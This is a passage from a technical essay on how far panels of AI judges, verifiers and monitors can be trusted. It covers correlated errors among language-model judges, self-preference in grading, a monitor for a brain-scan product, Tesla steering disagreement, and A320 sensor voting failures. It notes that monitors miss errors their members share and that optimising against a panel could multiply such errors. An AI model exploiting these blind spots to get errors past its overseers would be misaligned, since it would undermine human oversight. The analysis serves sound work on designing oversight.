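Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives the answer's tokens. If the verifier gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. If it gives each token 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. In Gorbett and Jana's illustration, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B gives that token a low probability.

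The experiments used seven open models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They compared 15 generator-verifier pairs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The baseline was the entropy of the generator's predictions, a standard measure of a model's confidence. The experiments also tested the verifier's entropy, which measures how unsure the verifier is at each position, regardless of which token the generator wrote there. The table gives the mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

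| Test | Generator's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Verifier's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA, with a passage to read | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity beat the generator's own entropy for 12 of the 15 pairs. The best pair was OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B, with an AUROC of 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than chance. The AUROC was unrelated to the gap in accuracy between the two models, so the verifier did not need to be more capable than the generator on this test.

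The method was weaker on trivia questions and on maths. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia questions with a passage, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that a verifier adds little if it has the same knowledge gaps as the model it checks. Cross-model perplexity can also penalise a correct answer because the verifier would have worded it differently.

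Asking the verifier to answer the question and checking whether the answers match often works better than cross-model perplexity, though it takes more computing. Among pairs whose verifier was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the model it checked, this method had a mean AUROC of 0.898 on GSM8K, against 0.623 for cross-model perplexity. On MMLU the two were about equal. The high score on maths is probably due largely to the strength of the verifiers. In one pair, the verifier, Qwen-7B, solved 90 per cent of the problems and Llama-1B solved 37 per cent, so Qwen's answers served almost as an answer key and the AUROC was 0.985. An operator checking the strongest available model would not have a more accurate model to use as the verifier.

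### Kohli's nine-judge panel

The most detailed audit of judgments, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), is much less encouraging. It used nine models from seven families as judges: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The judges were wrong on 28 to 36 per cent of the pairs.

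The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. By the effective-number formula, the nine judges therefore carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. Panels of five averaged 1.96, so going from five judges to nine added only 0.22 of an independent judge.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. A disagreement alarm could have detected 22 of these errors, because the judges split between the two wrong labels. It would have missed the other 29, on which all nine chose the same wrong label. The judges were unanimous on 319 items in total, so 9.1 per cent of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from independent judges.

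The majority verdict was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. Kohli calculated that a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. On two further sets of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The same happened on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, as a reward model does, so the result is not limited to sentence labelling. The panel there was right 92.7 per cent of the time and was worth 1.99 votes.

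Kohli also tried three other ways of counting the votes. Estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes alone lowered accuracy on the main dataset to 70.7 per cent, and its best result on any dataset closed about a tenth of the gap to independent voting. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items gave 72.2 per cent. Weighting them by the measured correlations between judges closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on another dataset. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the effective number of votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered accuracy.

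Human panels appeared to be about twice as independent, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sets of sentence pairs. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human labels rather than following particular people across items. The comparison also favours people because the correct label is defined as the one most people chose, so no item can mislead nearly all of them, whereas an item can easily mislead all nine models. The human figures are therefore weak evidence that a panel of people would avoid unanimous errors.

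### Shared wrong answers

Kohli's panel was small, but the pattern holds across hundreds of models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

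Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after controlling for models having the same developer or design. They found a similar relationship in 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They also showed that when a model's answers replace the answer key, weaker models look more accurate than they are, because the mistakes they share with that model count as correct.

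Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the link between answers and judgments directly. They measured the similarity of two models as

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two independent models that each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly agree on 82 per cent of them. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to every option.

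Goel and colleagues then had nine language models judge, without seeing the answer key, whether written answers from 39 models were correct. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the effect remained after controlling for the models' true accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was 10 percentage points more accurate. The mistakes of more capable models were also more alike.

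*Agreement Overstates Evidence* extends this to newer judges, which chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, with the average error correlation of 0.56 mentioned earlier. Five small open models were right 66 per cent of the time on average, with a correlation of 0.20. These figures imply that two leading judges are both wrong on about 5 per cent of items, compared with 16 per cent for two open ones. But when a leading judge is wrong, its partner is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for an open judge, so disagreement exposes a smaller share of the leading judges' errors.

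Mixing strong and weak judges made the panel more independent, but not the most accurate. The correlation between a leading judge and an open one was only 0.07. Adding the five open judges to six leading ones raised the effective number, which measures independence, from 1.9 to 3.8, partly because weak judges make many independent mistakes. The majority verdict of all 11 judges was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading judges from different developers alone.

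Several other audits from 2026 found correlated errors on very different subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. That figure overstates shared mistakes, because Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who correctly put an event's chance at 30 per cent both have an error of −0.7 if it happens and +0.3 if it does not, so their errors are perfectly correlated although neither made a mistake.

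Some of the audits also counted the items that every model got wrong. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models whether various writing systems had particular features. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions.

| Audit | What the models gave | Models | Items | Items that every model got wrong |
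|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | Judgments | 9 | 1,000 | 51 (5.1%) |
| *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, writing systems | Answers | 4 | 3,000 | 172 (5.7%) |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | Answers | 15 | 305 | 5 (1.6%) |
| Ding, graduate science | Answers | 4 | 46 | 6 (13%) |

The rates cannot be used to rank the panels, because the questions differ in difficulty and a larger panel is more likely to include at least one correct model. The last row is also based on very few items.

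### Resampling one model and asking another

Many systems put the same question to one model several times and treat agreement among its answers as a sign of confidence. This takes fewer resources than running a panel, but it measures only how much the model's answers vary because the program picks tokens partly at random. It can't reveal an error in the model's typical answer, because all the repetitions share that error.

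Suppose the correct estimate is 1,000, and a model answers 80,000, 100,000 and 125,000 on three attempts. The answers are close together, and further attempts will probably be near 100,000 too. If a second model answers 10,000, at least one of the models must be badly wrong. But both are too high, so the gap between them understates the first model's error.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured variation within and between models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models and expressed each error in powers of ten. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Thirty answers are therefore equivalent to only 1.10 independent answers if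 they come from one model and 1.65 if they come from different models.

Ding's audit shows that a model's agreement with itself can be misleading. When sampled 50 times per question, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time on 77 per cent of GPQA questions, and that answer was wrong on 48 per cent of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was about as accurate. Agreement was still weakly related to correctness for every model and test in the audit, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

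In Gorbett and Jana's results, a single answer from a verifier detected errors better than ten samples from the generator on MMLU (0.756 against 0.611) and GSM8K (0.898 against 0.728). The ten samples did slightly better on trivia questions without a passage. The verifiers in this comparison were all more accurate than the generators, so part of their advantage came from extra knowledge.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds in teams of five, the spread of the answers had fallen by 93 per cent, but the error their answers shared had barely changed. Disagreement used as an alarm should therefore be measured before the models see each other's answers.

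### Why the models fail together

The simplest explanation is that some items are hard for every model, as in the proof about separately written programs. Kohli tested this by grouping items by how much human labellers disagreed. Human disagreement explained only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5 per cent with finer groups. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adjusting for how often the open models failed left the correlation among the leading models almost unchanged, at 0.47.

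These tests show that items hard for people or weak models are a poor guide to which items are hard for strong models. A builder therefore cannot count on finding the panel's blind spots by asking people which cases look difficult. The tests do not rule out difficulty in the proof's sense, which is the share of similar models that fail on an item.

Difficulty alone also doesn't explain why models choose the same wrong answer. If they were guessing on hard questions, their guesses would scatter across the options. The figures of 60 and 87 per cent suggest that many models are drawn to particular wrong options. In the law test, models tended to pick a concrete, plausible option when the correct one was "both" or "none". Kohli's nine judges shared a tendency to see contradictions, which accounted for half of the 51 items they all got wrong, although only one item in six was really a contradiction.

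Models can be drawn to an option partly by its position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 per cent, though the sample was too small for a precise estimate. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) traced the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, to a preference for certain answer letters, but that pattern depended mainly on one small model. Answer options cannot fully explain the shared errors, because different models' errors were also strongly correlated on the estimation questions, which had no options. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but that tendency explained only about 17 per cent of the error that each model repeated on a question.

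Rival developers train their models on much of the same public text, including its misconceptions, which would explain why the models tend to choose the same wrong answers. Spiro found that the models' forecasting biases across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, and suggests that the models inherited these biases. Five topics are too few to establish this, and the resemblance disappeared for later questions.

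Having the same developer seems to explain only a small part of the overlap in models' errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on the larger leaderboard, where the average was already 30 points above chance. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. These results are consistent with a cause common to the whole industry, but none of these audits varied the training data, so they cannot separate its influence from that of similar designs and training methods. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning seems less likely to be responsible, because in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* it slightly lowered the correlation between the errors of three open models trained as judges.

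Some unanimous errors are mistakes in the answer key. One of the hardest law questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and two others depended on a document the models never received. Of the 51 items that all of Kohli's judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, so the official answer was often debatable. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 per cent of their answers as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 per cent.

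Errors in the answer key inflate the correlation between models' measured errors more when the models are accurate. Suppose 3 per cent of the answers in a key are wrong, and two models answer those items correctly, so the key marks both wrong. If the models err independently on 5 per cent of the remaining items, their measured errors have a correlation of 0.36. If they err independently on 35 per cent, the correlation is only 0.05. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that deliberately corrupting up to 10 per cent of the labels barely changed the correlation, but that test used the less accurate open models. A flawed key could therefore explain some of the rise in correlation among the best models. It is unlikely to explain most of the shared errors on the leaderboards, where models frequently chose the same wrong option across many questions.

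Of the possible causes of agreement on answers marked wrong, attractive wrong answers have the most direct support, and overlapping training data is a plausible reason for them. Errors in the answer key are harmless for a disagreement alarm, because the models' shared answer was correct. The other causes all produce real errors with little or no disagreement.

### How both results can be true

The nine judges are worth only two votes, but Kohli's published counts show that disagreement among them can still help detect errors. The majority verdict was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items. Flagging every item on which any judge dissents catches 251 of those errors (90 per cent), but it also flags 430 of the 720 correct verdicts (60 per cent). Ranking the items by the size of the split gives an AUROC of about 0.72.

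That is close to the 0.73 for cross-model perplexity on MMLU. The tasks and models differ, so the match is a coincidence, but the result shows that a panel with highly correlated errors can still be a moderately good detector. A model's own confidence misses all of its confident errors, while a second model misses only the ones it shares, so the second model can do better even if it shares many of them.

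Disagreement cannot reveal errors that all the models share. In Kohli's panel, the 29 unanimous errors and the 290 unanimous correct verdicts all have a vote split of zero, so no threshold separates them. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong verdicts, an operator would have to recheck every split verdict and about half of the unanimous ones, chosen at random. This would include about 80 per cent of the correct verdicts. Cross-model perplexity has the same limitation. When Llama-3-8B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, the average score was very high when only OLMo was wrong, but not when both models were wrong.

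Unanimity is still informative. In Kohli's panel, the error rate was 28.0 per cent over all items but 9.1 per cent where the panel was unanimous. The lower rate may be good enough for deciding which verdicts people should check first, but not for accepting verdicts unchecked where one error in eleven would do serious harm. These rates come from ordinary test items. Optimising a system against the panel, as in the experiment with four evaluators, could make unanimous errors much more common.

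An operator can estimate the floor by having people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. If 9 per cent of them are wrong, a sample of 100 would typically give an estimate between 3 and 15 per cent. Checking only the verdicts that set off the alarm would not give an estimate of the floor.

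## Evidence from systems in use: head scans, cars and aircraft

The audits gave panels test questions with known answers. Other committees have checked products that doctors, drivers and pilots use: a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain, a car's automated steering, and the sensors that help keep an airliner from stalling. The scan models output yes or no, the driving systems output a steering angle, and the aircraft sensors are small vanes that turn with the airflow and involve no learning. None of these outputs is a value estimate, so the detection rates do not carry over to critics or reward models. But the arithmetic of alarms for rare errors and the danger of a fault shared by several members are the same whatever the members output.

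### Five models checking a brain-scan product

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor for a product that detects bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared the product for sale. Its maker doesn't disclose its design or training data, so a hospital can't inspect the model's internal confidence.

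The monitor consists of five image networks with different architectures, all trained to answer the same yes-or-no question as the product. Its score is the share of the five that agree with the product, which differs slightly from the spread among the five. If all five detect no bleeding and the product detects some, the score is zero even though the five agree with one another.

Fang and colleagues trained the five networks on 18,370 scans from a public competition and tested them on 2,919 scans from their own institution, Stanford.

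| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one dissents | 848 | 454 |

If a hospital rechecked every scan on which any of the five dissented, it would recheck 1,302 scans, or 45 per cent of the total. This would catch 454 of the product's 592 errors (77 per cent), and the product would be wrong on 35 per cent of the rechecked scans. Among the 1,617 scans not rechecked, 138 verdicts (8.5 per cent) would still be wrong. In Kohli's panel of nine language models, 9.1 per cent of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

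Most of the errors were missed bleeds, the more dangerous kind. Fang and colleagues also divide each count into positive and negative cases, and these figures match the dataset's totals only if "positive" refers to the product's verdict, not the patient's condition. On that reading, the product missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds and reported bleeding on 60 of 1,604 clear scans. Of the 138 errors that no network disputed, 117 were missed bleeds. When the product and all five networks agreed, they were wrong in 12.1 per cent of the cases where they found no bleeding and 3.2 per cent of the cases where they reported it.

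The errors that the monitor missed mainly involved very faint bleeds and harmless features that closely resembled blood. Scans on which the networks disagreed often had milder versions of the same problems, such as a small bleed, or a tumour or calcium deposit that resembled one. Radiologists labelled a subset of 281 scans in detail. Among those with a bleed, the volume of blood best predicted full agreement between the networks. Among those without one, the best predictors were brain volume, the patient's age and the rotation of the image.

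Disagreement therefore flagged many moderately difficult scans but missed some of the hardest. The theory of separately written programs predicts such misses when an input misleads nearly every model.

The five networks also all started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs and then learned from the same competition scans. Fang and colleagues could not find out whether the product had been trained on those scans too. To test a case without overlapping training data, they retrained an open-source detector on half of the competition scans and trained the monitor on the other half. The results were similar, so overlapping data cannot fully explain the shared errors.

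Fang and colleagues also varied the number of networks from one to five. Adding networks generally helped the monitor detect errors, though the fifth helped little on one of their two measures.

### Prevalence and false alarms

Bleeding was far more common in the test set, at 45 per cent of scans, than in the hospital. Among 8,935 hospital scans taken between July and November 2024, the rate was 34.8 per cent for inpatients, 9.1 per cent for outpatients and 6.5 per cent for emergency patients. Fang and colleagues therefore resampled their data to simulate rates of 30, 15 and 5 per cent. Applying these three rates to the counts above shows how an alarm triggered by any disagreement would perform.

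| Scans with bleeding | Scans flagged | Alarms that find an error | Errors caught | Unanimous "no bleeding" verdicts that are wrong | Unanimous "bleeding" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 35% | 77% | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 45% | 25% | 76% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| 15% | 45% | 15% | 74% | 2.9% | 13.4% |
| 5% | 46% | 8% | 70% | 0.9% | 34.1% |

At the lowest rate, only about one alarm in twelve finds an error. At that rate, a unanimous "no bleeding" verdict is right more than 99 per cent of the time, but a unanimous "bleeding" verdict is wrong about a third of the time, because there are so many clear scans that all six models could misread. These figures assume that bleeds are equally hard to see in every department, which may not be true.

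The second column matters for monitoring the product over time. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking the level of agreement by day, week or month, since a change could reveal new equipment or a different mix of patients. But an operator who tracked only the share of scans with a dissent would miss a fall in the bleeding rate from 45 to 5 per cent, because that share would barely change even though the product's error rate would fall from 20 to 6 per cent.

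With advice from radiologists, Fang and colleagues sorted the product's verdicts into three groups by how many of the five networks agreed. They did not propose rechecking every verdict on which the networks disagreed.

| Product's verdict | More confidence | Similar confidence | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleeding | 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

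Only the last group sets off an alarm. At bleeding rates of 30, 15 and 5 per cent, correcting that group raised the accuracy of "bleeding" verdicts by a relative 4.7, 11 and 38 per cent, while false alarms fell from 0.89 to 0.14 per cent. Over the same range of bleeding rates, the relative gain for "no bleeding" verdicts fell from 3.4 to 0.41 per cent and false alarms rose from 1.1 to 1.4 per cent.

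These percentages are hard to compare because they have different denominators. The 38 per cent is a relative gain in the accuracy of "bleeding" verdicts, and that accuracy is below one half when bleeding is rare. The false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans. The table converts both to approximate counts per 10,000 scans, rounded to the nearest five.

| Scans with bleeding | "Bleeding" verdicts: errors corrected | "Bleeding" verdicts: false alarms | "No bleeding" verdicts: errors corrected | "No bleeding" verdicts: false alarms |
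|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85 | 90 | 230 | 110 |
| 15% | 100 | 45 | 115 | 130 |
| 5% | 115 | 15 | 40 | 140 |

As bleeding becomes rarer, a larger share of the product's "bleeding" verdicts are false, so a larger share of the alarms on them are right. Alarms on "no bleeding" verdicts are right less often, because fewer of those verdicts are false. Fang and colleagues conclude that alarms on "no bleeding" verdicts are worthwhile only at the 30 per cent rate. This assumes that an unnecessary review is about as bad as a missed bleed. At the 5 per cent rate, a hospital would review three or four scans unnecessarily for each missed bleed it found, and many hospitals might accept that.

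The stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more errors. Judging by the published percentages, about two thirds of the alarms in the original test set were correct, but they caught only about 120 of the 592 errors. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Fang and colleagues seem to have chosen the thresholds after looking at the product's accuracy on the same scans.

The best way to train the monitor also depended on prevalence. At 5 per cent prevalence, five small networks trained on 918 scans detected errors better than five large ones trained on all 18,370. Fang and colleagues suspect that the large networks had adapted too closely to the training scans, 41 per cent of which showed bleeding.

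These results come from a retrospective test on stored scans. The calculations assume that a radiologist would correct every error the monitor flagged, but the study did not measure how radiologists respond to the alarm. They might ignore it after many false alarms, or read a scan less carefully when all five networks agree with the product. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong verdict could give doctors false confidence. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training scans did not represent all groups equally well.

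### A second opinion on a car's steering

In an earlier project, *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) compared a product whose workings are secret with a single second network running beside it, and proposed alerting a person when the two disagree.

The first test used ImageNet photographs and two image classifiers, with ResNet-50 as the main system and VGG-16 as the check on it. The two networks chose different labels for 23.3 per cent of the 50,000 test images. Flagging those images caught 57.6 per cent of ResNet-50's errors, and 62.4 per cent of the flagged images were ones it had mislabelled. If a person corrected every flagged image, the error rate would fall from 25.2 to 10.7 per cent. Checking the same number of random images would lower it only to 19.3 per cent, and averaging the two networks' predictions would lower it only to 24.4 per cent.

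Disagreement was therefore much better than chance at identifying which images needed checking. But the two networks gave the same wrong label to about 5,300 images, or 14 per cent of those they agreed on.

The driving test used the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steered the car within its lane. Fridman and colleagues had 420 hours of recordings from 16 cars driving on Autopilot. They trained a network to predict the steering angle from changes in the video of the road over the previous second, then compared its predictions with the car's actual steering.

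The program limited each angle to between −10 and 10 degrees and divided it by 10. It then added up the differences over one second (30 video frames) and signalled disagreement if the total exceeded 10, which corresponds to an average gap of about 3.3 degrees.

Fridman and colleagues tested whether this signal could predict the end of automated steering, either because the driver took over or because Autopilot handed back control. Their dataset had 6,500 of these disengagements. They sampled equal numbers of short windows from around disengagements and from other driving, and the signal classified 90.4 per cent of the windows correctly.

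The paper's abstract describes that figure as the share of disengagements predicted among those that human annotators had labelled challenging. But the experiment treated every disengagement as a sign of a difficult scene, even though a driver may take over for an ordinary reason, such as leaving the motorway.

The balanced sample also understates the share of warnings that would be false alarms in ordinary driving. Each disengagement period lasted six seconds, from five seconds before the event to one second after it. If all 6,500 came from the 420 hours, these periods made up 2.6 per cent of the driving time. If the signal was wrong 9.6 per cent of the time on both kinds of window, in an average hour it would be on for about 84 seconds during disengagement periods and about 340 seconds during other driving. About a fifth of the warning time would be in disengagement periods.

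Some of those correct warnings may also have come too late to be predictions. The car's recorded steering angle includes the driver's input, so a driver who was already turning the wheel, or who took over in the last second of the period, would make the recorded angle differ from the network's output. The experiment did not separate disagreement caused by the driver from disagreement that began while Autopilot alone was steering.

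The second network was less independent than the name "arguing machines" suggests, because it learned to steer from recordings of Autopilot's steering. If Autopilot regularly misread a certain kind of lane marking and the driver didn't intervene, the network would have learned to make the same mistake, and the two would have agreed.

Fridman and colleagues also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, with a camera on the dashboard and a screen that showed both steering commands. The system compared the commands in under 200 milliseconds. During a demonstration in evening rush-hour traffic, it seemed to work reliably and warned of several difficult situations ahead. They published a video but did not report how many warnings were correct or how many difficult situations the system missed.

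### Flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the sea near Perpignan in France, killing all seven people on board. *Information Sheet I* from BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, describes the flight as a check of the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand.

The A320 has three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Flight computers normally prevent this by limiting how far the pilot can raise the nose, but they need a correct measurement of the angle.

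According to the findings from BEA's final report that Albright reproduces, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft three days before the flight without protecting the sensors. Water entered the first two sensors and froze at about 32,000 feet, causing their vanes to stick within about two minutes of each other. They stuck at local angles of 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal for cruising. The monitoring system did not warn the crew of the blockage.

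About 40 minutes later, the crew tested the protection against stalling. They slowed the aircraft and waited for the computers to intervene, but the frozen sensors still indicated a safe angle. The speed fell to 99 knots, and a stall warning sounded. BEA concluded from the timing of the warning that the third sensor was working.

By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to its full nose-up position. When the captain applied full power, the nose rose further and the crew lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

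The frozen sensors were one of several causes. The crew had no training for this kind of check flight and improvised the test at about 3,000 feet. The manual that Air New Zealand took the check from required at least 10,000 feet, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigation. More height would have given the crew more time to recover.

### How two wrong sensors outvote a right one

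The investigation of a similar failure six years later shows the voting rule most clearly. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing after take-off from Bilbao when two of its three sensors froze. The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigator, describes how the flight computers compared the three readings.

The computers average the readings from the three sensors and reject any sensor whose reading is too far from that average. As long as the first two sensors pass this check, the computers use only those two to control the aircraft. They use the third only to help expose a fault in one of the others.

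This works well if one sensor fails. If two fail at the same value, the rule favours them. Suppose the two frozen sensors read $a$ and the working one reads $b$. The average is $(2a+b)/3$, so the distances from it are

$$\text{working sensor: }\tfrac{2}{3}\lvert b-a\rvert,\qquad \text{each frozen sensor: }\tfrac{1}{3}\lvert b-a\rvert .$$

The working sensor is always twice as far from the average as each frozen one, so as the gap grows, it is the first to cross any threshold. Suppose the two frozen sensors read 4 degrees and the true angle is 13. The average is 7, so the working sensor is 6 degrees away from it and each frozen sensor is 3 degrees away. With a threshold of 5 degrees, the computers would reject the only correct reading.

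If Flight 888T's computers followed this rule, the third sensor could not have restored stall protection, whether or not the computers formally rejected that sensor. This is consistent with BEA's finding that the blockage of the first two sensors was enough to disable the protection.

In the 2014 incident, the frozen readings had the opposite effect and activated the protection when the aircraft was not stalling. The angle at which the protection activates falls as the aircraft flies faster. When it fell below the frozen value, the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the crew levelled it at about 27,000 feet, and the commander had to keep pulling back on the control stick to hold it there. The computers rejected the third sensor about a minute after the co-pilot switched off the autopilot.

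The aircraft then reported a fault in the third sensor. Technicians on the ground suggested by text message that the crew check the readings and, if necessary, switch off the unit that processed that sensor's data. The crew did so, and nothing improved. After looking at all three readings, the technicians realised that the first two sensors might be frozen. Switching off the second unit put the flight controls into a mode without this protection. The aircraft flew normally again 55 minutes after the computers had rejected the working sensor, and it landed safely.

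In this case, the system detected a real disagreement but identified the wrong sensor as faulty. An ensemble of critics that discards the member furthest from the average would have the same weakness. If four of five critics have learned the same misleading cue, discarding the fifth removes the only good estimate and reduces the spread, which makes the remaining estimates look more reliable.

A better clue was that the first sensor's reading had not changed since 7:56 and the second's since 7:57, although the aircraft had climbed, turned and dived. A check that compares each sensor with its own recent history could have found both faults without a vote. The same check would be of little use on a value estimate that is wrong but still changes normally from state to state.

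Flight 888T also had evidence from outside the group of sensors. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The frozen sensors made the two figures diverge, and a cockpit display showed the crew a message to check the weight. The fuel calculation was an anchor in the earlier sense, because its errors did not depend on ice in the sensors. Albright quotes BEA's finding that the crew did not notice the message.

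After the 2014 incident, Airbus told crews to disable the protection by switching off two of the three data units if this kind of failure occurred. European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day. A separate rule from the US Department of Transportation requires A320-family aircraft to have flight computers that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.
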